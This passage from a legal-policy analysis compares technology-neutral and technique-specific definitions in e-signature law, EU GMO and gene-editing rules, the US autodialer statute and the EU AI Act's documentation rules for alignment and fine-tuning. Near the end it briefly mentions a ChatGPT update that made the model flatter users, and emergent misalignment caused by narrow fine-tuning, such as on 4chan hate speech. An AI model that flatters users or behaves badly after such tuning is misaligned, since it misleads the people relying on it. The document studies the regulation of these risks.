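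Public-key signatures still worked, and they remained valid under the laws that replaced Utah's. The Act failed because most people signed things online in easier ways that its definition did not cover. A law written around RLHF could become irrelevant in the same way, even if some developers keep using RLHF for years.

Removing the definition also meant amending other laws. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* repealed 29 sections and amended 12 others, including parts of the laws on notaries, limited liability companies and controlled substances. Other statutes borrow a defined term over time, and legislators have to amend each of them when the term changes.

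### A sound, symbol or process

Utah already had the replacement in its code, having adopted a version of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 2000. UETA is a model statute for all the states, written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999). It starts from existing laws that assumed paper. UETA cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study that found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep canceled checks, which made it hard for banks to stop mailing the checks back. Rewriting every law that assumed paper would have taken decades.

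UETA instead applies functional equivalence, in which the drafter identifies the job the paper version did and gives the same legal effect to an electronic version that does it. A signature's job is to show that a person meant to be bound. UETA defines an electronic signature as "an electronic sound, symbol, or process" that is attached to or logically associated with a record and that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record".

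According to UETA's official comments, a name at the end of an email, a voice on an answering machine or a click on "I agree" can be a signature. Someone who uses a private key only to gain access to a system, without intending to sign, has not signed anything, however strong the cryptography. UETA kept Utah's requirement of intent but dropped its requirements about keys, certificates and licenses.

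The Act also defines "electronic", listing electrical, digital, magnetic, wireless, optical and electromagnetic technology and adding "or similar capabilities". The comments explain that a technology need not be electronic in the engineer's sense, because the Act should reach any medium from which people can retrieve information in a form they can perceive. The comments do not bind a court, but they provide a test for what counts as similar, which the phrase alone does not.

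A functional definition can still name the wrong function. In 2023 Utah brought back the term "digital signature", this time for a tamper-evident electronic seal "equivalent in function and status to a notary seal". The National Notary Association criticized the bill as confused in *UT House Bill 470*. A notary's seal shows that an official witnessed or checked something, whereas a tamper-evident seal shows that nobody has altered the file since it was sealed.

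### The federal rule against favorites

The Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (ESIGN) became federal law on June 30, 2000. According to FindLaw's *E-Signature Laws Click Into Action*, it uses essentially the same definition as UETA. Under ESIGN, nobody may deny a signature legal effect solely because it is electronic.

Under title 15, section 7002 of the U.S. Code, Congress also let states modify, limit or supersede that rule in only two ways. A state can enact UETA as the commissioners approved it in 1999, or it can set alternative procedures. These procedures must be consistent with ESIGN, and they must not require a specific technology or "accord greater legal status or effect to" one. If a state adopts such procedures after June 30, 2000, its law must also refer to ESIGN by name.

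Suppose a state accepts every kind of electronic signature on the sale of a used car, but requires its courts to presume that a signature is genuine if the buyer made it with a fingerprint reader. A buyer without a fingerprint reader can still sign, but the law fails the condition because it gives one technology a better legal position. Utah's presumptions gave public-key cryptography the same advantage.

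Government purchasing is an exception. A state may require a particular technology when it buys software or signs contracts with suppliers, as any large customer might, but it may not pass laws that favor that technology in other people's contracts.

### Europe's tiers

The European Commission considered the same problem in 1998. Most European discussion concerned public-key signatures, but the Commission expected other ways of authenticating documents to appear and concluded that a directive should be technology-neutral. The preamble reproduced in EU Monitor's *Directive 1999/93* calls for an approach "open to various technologies and services".

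The directive combined a neutral base rule with a stronger effect for signatures that met additional requirements. Its implementation was uneven. A study for the Commission, summarized by Kelm, in *On the implementation of the 1999 European Directive on electronic signatures*, recommended work to make products and national schemes compatible with one another. In 2014 the EU replaced the directive with the eIDAS regulation, which applies directly in every member state and has three tiers:

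| Tier | What the signature needs | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Electronic data that a person uses to sign | A court may not reject it solely because it is electronic or not qualified |
| Advanced | A unique link to the signer, the ability to identify the signer, creation under the signer's sole control, and a way to detect later changes | The same protection, plus anything that national law adds |
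| Qualified | Everything an advanced signature needs, plus a certificate from a supervised provider and an approved signing device | Equal to a handwritten signature |

The article on legal effects in the European Union's *Electronic signatures* gives a qualified signature, the top tier, "the equivalent legal effect of a handwritten signature". It also protects signatures below that tier.

The four requirements for an advanced signature describe properties and mention no algorithm. The technical detail is in implementing acts, which the Commission can change without a new regulation. In one, the European Commission (2025) cites dated versions of technical standards and a separate list of agreed cryptographic mechanisms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which revised eIDAS, kept the tiers and encouraged regular updating.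 A 2026 European Commission act on signature formats cites that revision and provides for its own review as technologies and standards change.

### Whether a neutral law leaves people guessing

When ESIGN was new, Udell (2000), in *Digital Signature Laws*, complained that electronic signatures were now legal in the abstract while "nobody yet knows the concrete implications". He later recalled being dismayed that Congress had given no guidance on keys or certification authorities. He had come to accept that governments should not prescribe these, but he kept changing his mind.

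A hotel owner might receive an email that reads "Agreed, Maria" in reply to a $40,000 building contract. Under UETA, the name is a valid signature if Maria put it there and meant to sign. If she denies writing it, the owner has to prove she did, using email records, earlier dealings or other evidence. UETA leaves the rules of proof to other law and doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. A public-key signature would have been stronger evidence. A lawyer quoted by BizWest (2000) thought such signatures were sometimes better than ink because they are harder to dispute.

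Handwritten signatures have the same weakness, since people forge them and deny genuine ones. UETA's drafters wanted the law to treat electronic and handwritten signatures equally, and they never promised that electronic ones would be more certain. The objection is strongest for large deals between strangers. *Clear Signatures, Obscure Signs* (Scoville 1999) distinguishes signatures good enough for a six-dollar trade among friends from those good enough for a six-figure trade between strangers, but UETA uses one definition for both.

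The European tiers let the parties get certainty when they need it. If Maria had used a qualified signature under eIDAS, the hotel owner would have known in advance that it counted as handwritten. According to Adobe's *Electronic Signature Laws & Regulations*, a qualified signature is also presumed authentic, so Maria would have had to rebut that presumption. This answers Udell well, but only at the top tier. The software vendor signotec considers advanced signatures sufficient for most business processes (*The eIDAS Regulation and the Digital Signatures Act for businesses*, 2026). With an advanced or simple signature, the parties know that a court will admit it as evidence, but not how much weight it will carry.

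The top tier also brings back some of Utah's problem, because it requires a certificate and the Commission cannot remove that requirement through an implementing act. A new technique that identified signers without certificates could have all four advanced properties and still never gain the legal effect of a handwritten signature. The harm would be limited, because the base rule would still protect the technique and it could qualify as advanced from its first day. An American state would have more difficulty adopting the top tier, because the certificate requirement might count as favoring a technology under section 7002.

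For alignment training, the functional pattern would start with a base definition that covers any process a developer adopts with the intent to shape what a model does, refuses or values. If the process also had properties listed in the law, such as records that let an outsider trace whose judgements shaped the model, it would have a stronger legal effect, such as a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

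## Gene editing and autodialers: two laws tied to a technique

Utah's definition of a digital signature granted a privilege, so people who preferred another technique could ignore it. The European Union's law on genetically modified organisms and the US law on automated phone calls also named techniques, but they imposed duties, and disputes over their wording went to court. In Europe, gene-edited plants came under rules that many plant scientists considered unnecessary for them. Much automated calling and texting in the United States fell outside a rule that many consumers thought covered it.

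### Europe's definition and its lists

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines a genetically modified organism, or GMO, as any organism, except a human being, whose genetic material someone has changed in a way that does not happen through mating or natural recombination. Anyone who wants to grow a GMO outdoors or sell it must first assess the environmental risks and get consent from a national authority. GMOs on sale must carry a label, and the company responsible must keep monitoring them.

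Lists of techniques accompany this general definition. Annex I A names three kinds that count as genetic modification, including the direct injection of genetic material prepared outside the organism. The list begins with "inter alia", Latin for "among other things", so it can also cover techniques that nobody used in 2001. The annex also names some that do not count, such as in vitro fertilization. Annex I B exempts two techniques that do count. One is a form of plant cell fusion, and the other is listed only as "mutagenesis".

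Mutagenesis means causing mutations artificially. Breeders traditionally expose seeds or plant cells to radiation or chemicals and keep the few plants that turn out useful. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Confédération paysanne and Others* (2023), the exposure produces mutations 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than they arise spontaneously. The techniques are exempt, according to the directive's preamble, because they have conventional uses and "a long safety record".

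*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) traces CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing tool, to work that Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. CRISPR lets a breeder change DNA at a chosen spot, for example to switch off a gene that makes wheat vulnerable to mildew. The resulting plant might have exactly the same DNA as one produced through random mutations caused by radiation. The word "mutagenesis" fits both methods, but only the older method, radiation, had a long safety record.

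The legislators had provided no quick way to settle the question. Article 27 of the directive let the Commission, working with a committee, update several annexes as technology advanced, but not Annex I.

### How the Court of Justice read "mutagenesis"

In 2015 the Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight associations challenged the exemption of certain kinds of mutagenesis from French GMO law. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the directive. The Court ruled on July 25, 2018, in case C-528/16.

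The Court first had to decide whether a plant made by mutagenesis is a GMO. Annex I A does not mention mutagenesis, but the words "inter alia" leave its list open, so the Court applied the directive's general definition. Radiation, chemicals and gene editing all alter genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally, so the resulting plants are GMOs. The catch-all worked because the directive also had a general definition to apply, which a bare phrase like "or other similar techniques" does not provide.

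The exemption was harder to interpret, because the word "mutagenesis" on its own covers gene editing. Michal Bobek, the advocate general who advised the Court, had recommended that reading. The Court instead read the word in light of the preamble. The legislators had exempted methods with a long record of safe use, and methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 had no comparable record. The Court added that the new methods might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes and could produce new varieties much faster than random mutagenesis. Exempting them would have undermined the directive's precautionary aim, so gene-edited plants needed the full GMO procedure.

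EU Law Analysis (2018), a legal blog, quotes a Professor Jansson, who had a gene-edited cabbage: "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO." Other scientists called the decision catastrophic or absurd. Jansson was right that the plant had not changed, but the Court was deciding which methods the legislators had trusted in 2001, and they could not have trusted one that did not yet exist.

The ruling also put in doubt the status of a more conventional method, random mutagenesis "in vitro", in which breeders treat cells in a dish and then regrow whole plants from them. In the "in vivo" version, they treat whole plants or parts of plants. In 2020 the Conseil d'État concluded that the in vitro version had mainly developed after 2001 and was not exempt. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), the French authorities did not carry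 out this decision, partly because the Commission opposed separate rules for the two versions. The union and the associations went back to the Conseil d'État to ask for a penalty payment, and it sent the Court of Justice a second set of questions.

In February 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union set a more precise test in case C-688/21. A variation on an established method loses the exemption only if its new features are likely to cause genetic changes that differ, in kind or in how fast they occur, from those the established method causes. The Court reasoned that without this limit, any adjustment to a technique could end its exemption, which would make the exemption pointless. It also found that growing cells in a dish does not by itself disqualify a method, partly because the directive leaves other techniques that use cell cultures outside its controls.

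In 2018, whether a method was exempt depended on its history. From 2023 it also depended on the changes the method causes, which brought an exemption based on mechanism somewhat closer to one based on outcomes. But the Court left gene editing subject to the law.

### The 2026 regulation counts changes to DNA

The EU's governments asked the European Commission for a study in November 2019. The study, published in April 2021, concluded that GMO law was not fit for plants made with certain new techniques. The Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted them on June 17, 2026. According to the Commission, the new rules entered into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028. Until then, the existing GMO rules still cover gene-edited plants.

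The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers two families of techniques. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at chosen locations. Cisgenesis inserts genetic material from the same species or from one that breeders could cross with it. Editing often requires breeders to insert foreign DNA temporarily, but none of it may remain in the finished plant.

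The regulation then divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones and, apart from a ban in organic farming and some labeling, escape the GMO rules. Category 2 plants stay under an adapted version of those rules. A category 1 plant has to meet these limits:

- In targeted mutagenesis, each substitution or insertion involves no more than 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. A deletion may be any length.
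- No protein-coding sequence contains more than three of these changes.
- In cisgenesis, an inserted or substituted sequence may be any length but must be a continuous stretch from the breeding gene pool. It must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already occurs in that gene pool.
- The plant has no more than 20 changes in total per monoploid genome, meaning per basic set of chromosomes.

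The last limit allows 40 changes in maize, which has two sets of chromosomes, and 120 in bread wheat, which has six. A breeder can insert up to 20 new DNA letters into a wheat gene and still qualify for category 1. A longer insertion can qualify only if it is a continuous stretch from a plant that can cross with wheat and it meets the conditions for cisgenesis.

These numbers measure how closely a plant resembles the results of conventional breeding rather than how dangerous it is, since changing one letter of DNA can have a larger effect than deleting a thousand. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that plants that could also arise through conventional breeding carry risks comparable to those of conventionally bred plants, so officials check the criteria without assessing the risks of the individual plant.

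However small the genetic change, a plant cannot be in category 1 if the breeder intended it to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. The breeder has to declare that neither trait was intended and supply scientific evidence linking the genetic changes to the intended traits. The regulation thus combines all three kinds of definition. The technique used brings a plant within its scope, a measured result can place the plant in category 1, and the breeder's purpose can exclude it from that category.

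The Commission may update the numerical criteria without a new regulation if it publishes a scientific report showing that they no longer match what nature and conventional breeding can produce. The Parliament or the Council can block an update or revoke the power. The Commission cannot change the definitions of targeted mutagenesis and cisgenesis this way, so a future technique that fits neither would start under the 2001 rules. Regnault-Roger and colleagues list the lack of a new route for gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms among the reform's remaining limitations.

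Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) argued that the Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that large seed companies had long advocated the new model, while campaign groups called it a backdoor deregulation of GMOs. In another report, EUbusiness describes a shift toward regulating plants by "what they finally look like genetically and not how they were made". That is only partly accurate, because radiation breeding stays exempt however many mutations it causes.

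### Canada's rule and the case for looking at the process

Canada regulates "plants with novel traits". A breeder needs approval to release a plant with a trait that is new to that crop in Canada and could affect the environment, whether the trait came from gene editing, radiation or ordinary crossing. In the 1990s, Canadian regulators reviewed a herbicide-tolerant canola that breeders had made by chemical mutagenesis, a method that the EU exempts.

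The table compares how the rules treat the same two traits made in different ways, assuming that the gene-edited plants meet the numerical limits.

| Plant | EU rules until July 2028 | EU rules from July 2028 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildew-resistant wheat made with radiation | Exempt | Exempt | Review only if the trait is new and could affect the environment |
| Mildew-resistant wheat made by gene editing | Full GMO rules | Category 1 | Same as for radiation |
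| Herbicide-tolerant canola made with radiation | Exempt | Exempt | Review if the trait is new to the crop |
| Herbicide-tolerant canola made by gene editing | Full GMO rules | Category 2 | Same as for radiation |

Canada's rule treats similar plants the same way, but it gives breeders less certainty because they have to judge whether a trait is new enough and important enough to need approval, rather than count nucleotides. In 2023 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency published updated guidance to help breeders decide when to notify the agency.

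A trait-based rule also depends on regulators knowing which traits matter. Nobody may know what unintended changes a new method makes, and its track record is then among the best evidence available. Caution also matters because, as the preamble to the 2001 directive notes, living organisms reproduce and cross borders, and the effects of releasing them may be irreversible. Some effects of a trait appear only in the field, but a breeder knows the method before the first field trial. A rule triggered by the method only requires somebody to examine the plant before release.

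This argument weakens as experience accumulates. By the time of the Commission's 2021 study, there was considerable evidence about the safety of plants made by targeted mutagenesis and cisgenesis, but officials could not use it to exempt the plants. A process-based rule therefore needs a way to remove a technique from its list once people understand it.

Process rules are also hard to enforce. When two plants have identical DNA, a laboratory cannot tell which one came from gene editing, so an inspector would need the breeder's records. An organic farmer who wants to avoid gene-edited seed cannot detect it by testing either, which is a good reason to require disclosure of the process. The new regulation still requires seed from category 1 plants to carry the label "NGT-1", and a public database will summarize the techniques used. Lawmakers can therefore base approval on the result and disclosure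 on the process. This approach would also work for AI models.

### An autodialer and its number generator

The US Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991, when telemarketers used machines that dialed numbers at random or in sequence. The Act generally bans the use of an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, to call cell phones without consent. Courts also apply it to text messages. A recipient can sue for $500 per call or message, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

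According to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the Act defines an autodialer as equipment that can "store or produce" phone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and can dial them. Facebook offered to text its users when someone tried to log in to their accounts from a new device. Noah Duguid received these alerts although he had never had a Facebook account, and he could not stop them. He sued on behalf of himself and others.

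Facebook's system texted numbers from a stored list and used no random or sequential number generator. Duguid argued that the law required a generator only for machines that "produce" numbers, so any machine that stored numbers and dialed them automatically was an autodialer. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge dismissed his case, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it. The law firm Troutman Pepper (2021) notes that the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had taken the narrower view, so the same equipment could be legal in Chicago and illegal in San Francisco.

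The Supreme Court sided with Facebook in April 2021, and all nine justices agreed on the outcome. SCOTUSblog calls Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion "strikingly textualist", meaning it relied closely on the words of the statute. The phrase about number generators comes after a comma at the end of the clause, and the Court read it as applying to both verbs. If a hotel sign reads "Guests may borrow or buy towels, using a room card", most people would expect to need a card for either. Duguid objected that a number generator does not store anything. The Court agreed that the wording sounds odd in everyday speech but noted that devices patented as early as 1988 used a generator to store numbers for later calls.

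According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2021), the Court also found that Congress had targeted equipment that might dial emergency lines at random or tie up all of a business's consecutively numbered lines. Duguid's reading would "capture virtually all modern cell phones", which can store numbers and dial them automatically, so ordinary people could be liable for routine use of their phones. Duguid warned that the narrow reading would allow a flood of robocalls. The Court replied, in a passage quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson, that it "cannot rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology".

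### What the ruling left outside the law

After the decision, a device that "merely stores and then automatically dials" numbers is not an autodialer, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) puts it. A company can load a million numbers and text all of them without triggering this part of the Act. Lawyers for consumers then argued more narrowly that a system is an autodialer if it uses a random number generator to decide the order in which it calls a stored list. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in 2022.

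Whether this makes the definition under-inclusive depends on the harm the Act was meant to prevent. The ruling fits the danger the Court identified, because a company that texts its own list is unlikely to block a hospital's emergency line. It fits badly if the Act was meant to spare people unwanted automated calls. The government received 3.7 million complaints about such calls in 2019, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Those complaints came before the ruling, so they show how common the problem was but not how the ruling affected it.

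The Act still separately restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", whatever equipment dials the number, and rules against telemarketing to people on the national do-not-call list also remain. The wording about voices has aged better than the autodialer definition. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) confirmed that it covers voices generated by AI, a technology that Congress could not have had in mind in 1991. The wording describes what the person answering the phone hears, unlike the autodialer definition, which describes a component that the person cannot observe.

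### Florida broadens the definition, then narrows it

Florida enacted its own rule less than three months after the Supreme Court's decision. From July 2021, a business needed prior written consent for a sales call that involved "an automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers". The statute did not mention number generators, so it covered software that called numbers from a stored list. It applied only to sales calls, which excluded most uses of an ordinary cell phone and would have excluded Facebook's login alerts.

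But Florida did not define "automated system", and because of the word "or", automatic dialing alone was enough. A salesperson who personally chose each customer and clicked on a name to call might have been using an illegal system. People could sue for at least $500 per call, and many class actions followed.

In May 2023 Florida's legislature changed "selection or dialing" to "selection and dialing". The law no longer covers someone who chooses each number by hand. But a company whose staff compiled a list of a million people can now argue that its software only dials, which reopens part of the gap the state had set out to close.

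Another 2023 amendment depends less on technology. Before suing over text messages, a recipient must reply "STOP", and the sender has 15 days to comply. A court can check whether messages continued after the 15 days without knowing anything about the sender's software. But a business can send the first unwanted messages without being sued for them.

### Costs and repairs

The American law became too narrow and the European law too broad because they named the outdated technique in different kinds of clause. The American law used it to define the duty, so the duty did not cover newer equipment. The European law used it to define an exemption from an open-ended duty, so newer methods of mutagenesis fell under the duty automatically.

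In Europe, the error harmed breeders and researchers, along with people who might have wanted their products. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) gives low-gluten wheat as an example of such a product. People who believe that gene editing still needs a full risk assessment would not call this an error. In the United States, the people harmed were those who received unwanted calls and texts. Before 2021, businesses in regions where courts read the definition broadly could also be sued for using ordinary calling software.

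Europe took much longer to repair its law. The new regulation came nearly eight years after the 2018 judgment and will not apply until almost ten years after it. Florida responded to *Duguid* in less than three months and corrected its response about two years later, but it could change the law only for Florida. Congress had many opportunities to change the definition of an autodialer before the case reached the Supreme Court, but it left the definition alone when it amended the Act in 2015 and 2019.

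In both cases the courts had to choose between two readings of an old text, neither of which fitted the new technology well. The European judges could have followed Bobek in 2018, which would have freed gene-edited plants at once, but it would also have exempted much more extensive edits from any GMO review. They could not have invented a limit of 20 nucleotides. The American justices could have adopted Duguid's reading, but it would have covered ordinary cell phones as well. The FCC had tried to fill the gap since 2003 by interpreting "autodialer" to include some systems that call from lists. A federal appeals court set aside its broad interpretation in 2018, partly because it would have covered every smartphone.

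Legislators could have drawn a line between those readings or given an agency clear power to draw one. In 2001, the EU's legislators could have given the Commission that power by adding Annex I to the annexes it could update. They have now delegated power over the numerical criteria, although when they wrote the EU AI Act, they had dropped a list of techniques that the Commission could have updated.

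A law might exempt reinforcement learning from outside testing because regulators have long experience with RLHF. A court that follows the 2018 judgment could then refuse the exemption to a developer who uses rubric scores from an AI judge, even if the finished model behaves the same way. If a law instead requires testing for models trained "using reinforcement learning", a developer could switch to DPO and, on the reasoning in *Duguid*, would have no duty to test.

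## The EU AI Act: a deleted list of techniques and an undefined "alignment"

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mentions alignment and fine-tuning but defines neither. Its first draft relied on a list of techniques, as the GMO directive does, while the final version relies on what a system can do. Technical terms remain in the Act's annexes and in guidance from the European Commission. The Commission can change most of that wording without a new law.

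### How the list disappeared

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Article 3(1) of the proposal defined an AI system as software that had been developed with at least one technique from Annex I and could produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The first of Annex I's three entries was machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. The second was approaches based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. The third was statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimization methods.

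Article 4 of the proposal would have let the Commission update the annex by delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself and that the Parliament or the Council can block. But the Commission could have added only techniques with characteristics similar to those already in the annex. A technique unlike those would still have needed new legislation, and lawyers could have argued about what counted as similar, just as they would over "or other similar techniques".

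The list's breadth caused more trouble than the risk that it would go out of date. Almost any program that calculates something from data uses a statistical approach, so an insurer's spreadsheet that fits a line to past claims to predict next year's would have been an AI system. To separate AI from simpler software, the Council, which represents the national governments, named only machine learning and approaches based on logic and knowledge in its December 2022 text. It also deleted the annex and the power to update it. The Parliament's June 2023 text named no techniques and borrowed heavily from the definition of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

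The final Article 3(1) is close to the OECD's wording. It covers a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. According to the preamble, the legislators wanted to match international definitions, leave room for rapid technical change, and exclude software that only follows rules people wrote. A chatbot meets the definition however its developer trained it, so a switch from RLHF to DPO does not affect whether it is covered. The insurer's spreadsheet is harder to classify, because the Act does not explain how much inference is enough.

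### Techniques return in the guidance

In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the definition. They explain "infers" mainly by naming techniques, including supervised, unsupervised, self-supervised, reinforcement and deep learning, and approaches based on logic and knowledge. Much of the third entry from 2021 also returned, but as exclusions. The guidelines exclude some software for mathematical optimization, basic data processing, older rule-of-thumb methods such as those in traditional chess programs, and simple predictions based on averages. The insurer's spreadsheet is probably excluded too.

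Some of these exclusions fit the Act poorly. In the guidelines, the Commission excludes certain uses of linear and logistic regression but accepts that these methods can infer. Article 3(1) has no exception for methods that infer only a little, so a court could disagree with the Commission. Still, a list does less harm in guidance than it would have done in the 2021 proposal's definition, which would have left software built with an unlisted technique outside the law. Under the final text, such software is an AI system if it infers, whether or not the guidelines mention the technique.

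The Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, also combine a broad legal test with technical guidance. The definition mentions training "using self-supervision at scale" only as an example. The test is whether the model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Companies cannot easily check this, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative compute threshold. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify even at 10²⁴. The Commission had first consulted on a lower figure, but raised it because some of the models used to set it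 were noncommercial research projects. The process took less than three months from consultation to final guidelines.

### What developers have to write down

The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The public does not see it. Open-source developers are generally exempt unless their model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

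The AI Act's *Annex XI* sets out the minimum contents of the technical documentation. Every provider must describe its "training methodologies and techniques", its key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It must also report the type and origin of its data, the number of data points, and how it obtained and selected the data. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also describe in detail any measures for conducting adversarial testing and "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

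The lack of definitions leaves room for confusion. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* notes that engineers use "fine-tuning" to mean updating all of a model's weights, updating some of them, or training small add-on modules. The Act also uses the term in different ways. One preamble passage, on counting computation, treats fine-tuning as a way to enhance a model's capabilities, another treats it as a way to turn one model into a new one, and Annex XI lists it beside alignment as a kind of adaptation. A developer that used DPO to make a chatbot more polite could call the work alignment, fine-tuning or both.

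This matters less than it might, because "alignment" and "fine-tuning" are only examples of "model adaptations", so a developer cannot leave out a process merely by arguing that it was neither. The broader term also has limits. Filtering pre-training text is not an adaptation, since there is no model to adapt yet, but developers must still include it in their description of the data, where the annex mentions "cleaning, filtering, etc." Activation steering does adapt a model's behavior, but it has no obvious place under training techniques because it involves no training.

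The grammar is also ambiguous. The developer may have to describe its model adaptations themselves, or only the measures for conducting them, such as staffing, tools and internal approvals. The second reading is more literal, but the first makes more sense of the requirement, because the AI Office would learn little from a list of approval procedures about how a developer had changed its model. The outcome in *Duguid* depended on a similar question about which words a phrase governs.

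Suppose two firms each have a model with systemic risk and train it to suggest seeing a doctor instead of diagnosing illnesses. Firm A uses RLHF, with crowd workers comparing answers. Firm B uses on-policy distillation, with a teacher model that follows a written rubric. Their documentation might contain these entries:

| Annex XI requirement | Firm A: RLHF | Firm B: on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
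| Training techniques | A reward model fitted to human comparisons, then reinforcement learning | The student writes answers, and training moves its probabilities toward the teacher's |
| What the model is "designed to optimise for" | A high score from the reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model | Closeness to the teacher |
| Data | Prompts and comparisons, with their number, origin and method of selection | Prompts and the student's own answers |
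| Model adaptations | Alignment and fine-tuning | Alignment and fine-tuning, or just "distillation" |

Firm B accurately states what its model optimizes for but does not mention illnesses or doctors. Those details are in its rubric, and the annex does not mention rubrics. Firm A's answer is only slightly better, since it leaves out what the crowd workers preferred. Either firm could instead write that its model is designed to give safe and helpful answers, which describes a purpose and would remain true after almost any change of method. The annex does not specify whether firms must describe what the model optimizes for or its purpose. A sample answer in the documentation form that accompanies the EU's Code of Practice combines the two, describing a model that learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences to align it with human values. The AI Office's best argument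 for seeing Firm B's rubric is probably that firms must explain their key design choices.

The firms would also disclose different amounts about the people whose judgements shaped their models. Firm A must report where its comparisons came from, although the annex does not specifically require it to report how often its workers agreed. If Firm B's teacher also learned from human comparisons, Firm B can argue that those comparisons were training data for the teacher, not the student, and leave them out.

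The rules for counting computation have a similar gap. The European Commission says developers need not count the computation used to train reward models, or the teacher models used in distillation, when estimating whether a model has passed the 10²⁵ threshold. Both firms can therefore leave out the model that conveyed the preferences. But they must count the computation for answers they generate for training and then discard, so a firm that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100.

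Under its guidelines, the Commission counts any computation that directly contributes to updating the model's weights, whatever its purpose. Otherwise, a firm might argue that teaching a model to refuse requests does not count, because the Act's preamble refers to computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model".

When a provider develops its own model further, even after release, the Commission still treats it as the same model. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, so an update like the April 2025 one that led ChatGPT to flatter its users would now require the provider to revise its description of the training.

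### The one-third rule

Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. The Act's preamble says that others may fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but the Act does not specify when a company that does this becomes a provider. The Commission's guidelines say this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

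If the original training run took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, another company would have to use more than 10²⁵ operations to modify the model before it became a provider. That is also the threshold for presuming that a new model has systemic risk. A run of 10²² operations that changed the model's behavior would use about 0.03 percent of the original computation and one thousandth of the amount required to become a provider.

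A run of that size can contain a lot of training. By the guidelines' rule of thumb, training a large language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the original model has 400 billion parameters, 10²² operations would cover about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 8 million answers of 500 tokens each. InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000.

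A company that doesn't know and can't estimate how much computation the original took must use a fixed figure instead. For a model with systemic risk, that figure is one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In the example above, this is a third of the amount that would apply if the company knew the true total.

A company that exceeds the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks.

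The European Commission reasons that a modification that large probably uses a great deal of new data, which matters for copyright, and may change the model's risks in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. It chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more computation than training a small one, so a fixed threshold would treat companies that modify large models more harshly. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold but expects more to do so as companies use more computation. Its *General FAQ* adds that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden.

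### The objection that behavior is cheap to change

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, object that computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risks. Even minimal fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of examples unexpectedly makes a model behave badly in other areas. Some modifications involve no training, such as a new system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request). The *Six-Dimensional Taxonomy* paper adds activation steering as another example of modification without training.

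Hacker and Holweg imagine an organization that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech from the online forum 4chan. If the organization is not a provider, it has no duty to assess or mitigate the new risks, and the original developer may not know about the change. Hacker and Holweg use the example to argue that some modifiers must count as providers, but this organization almost certainly would not count as one under the one-third rule.

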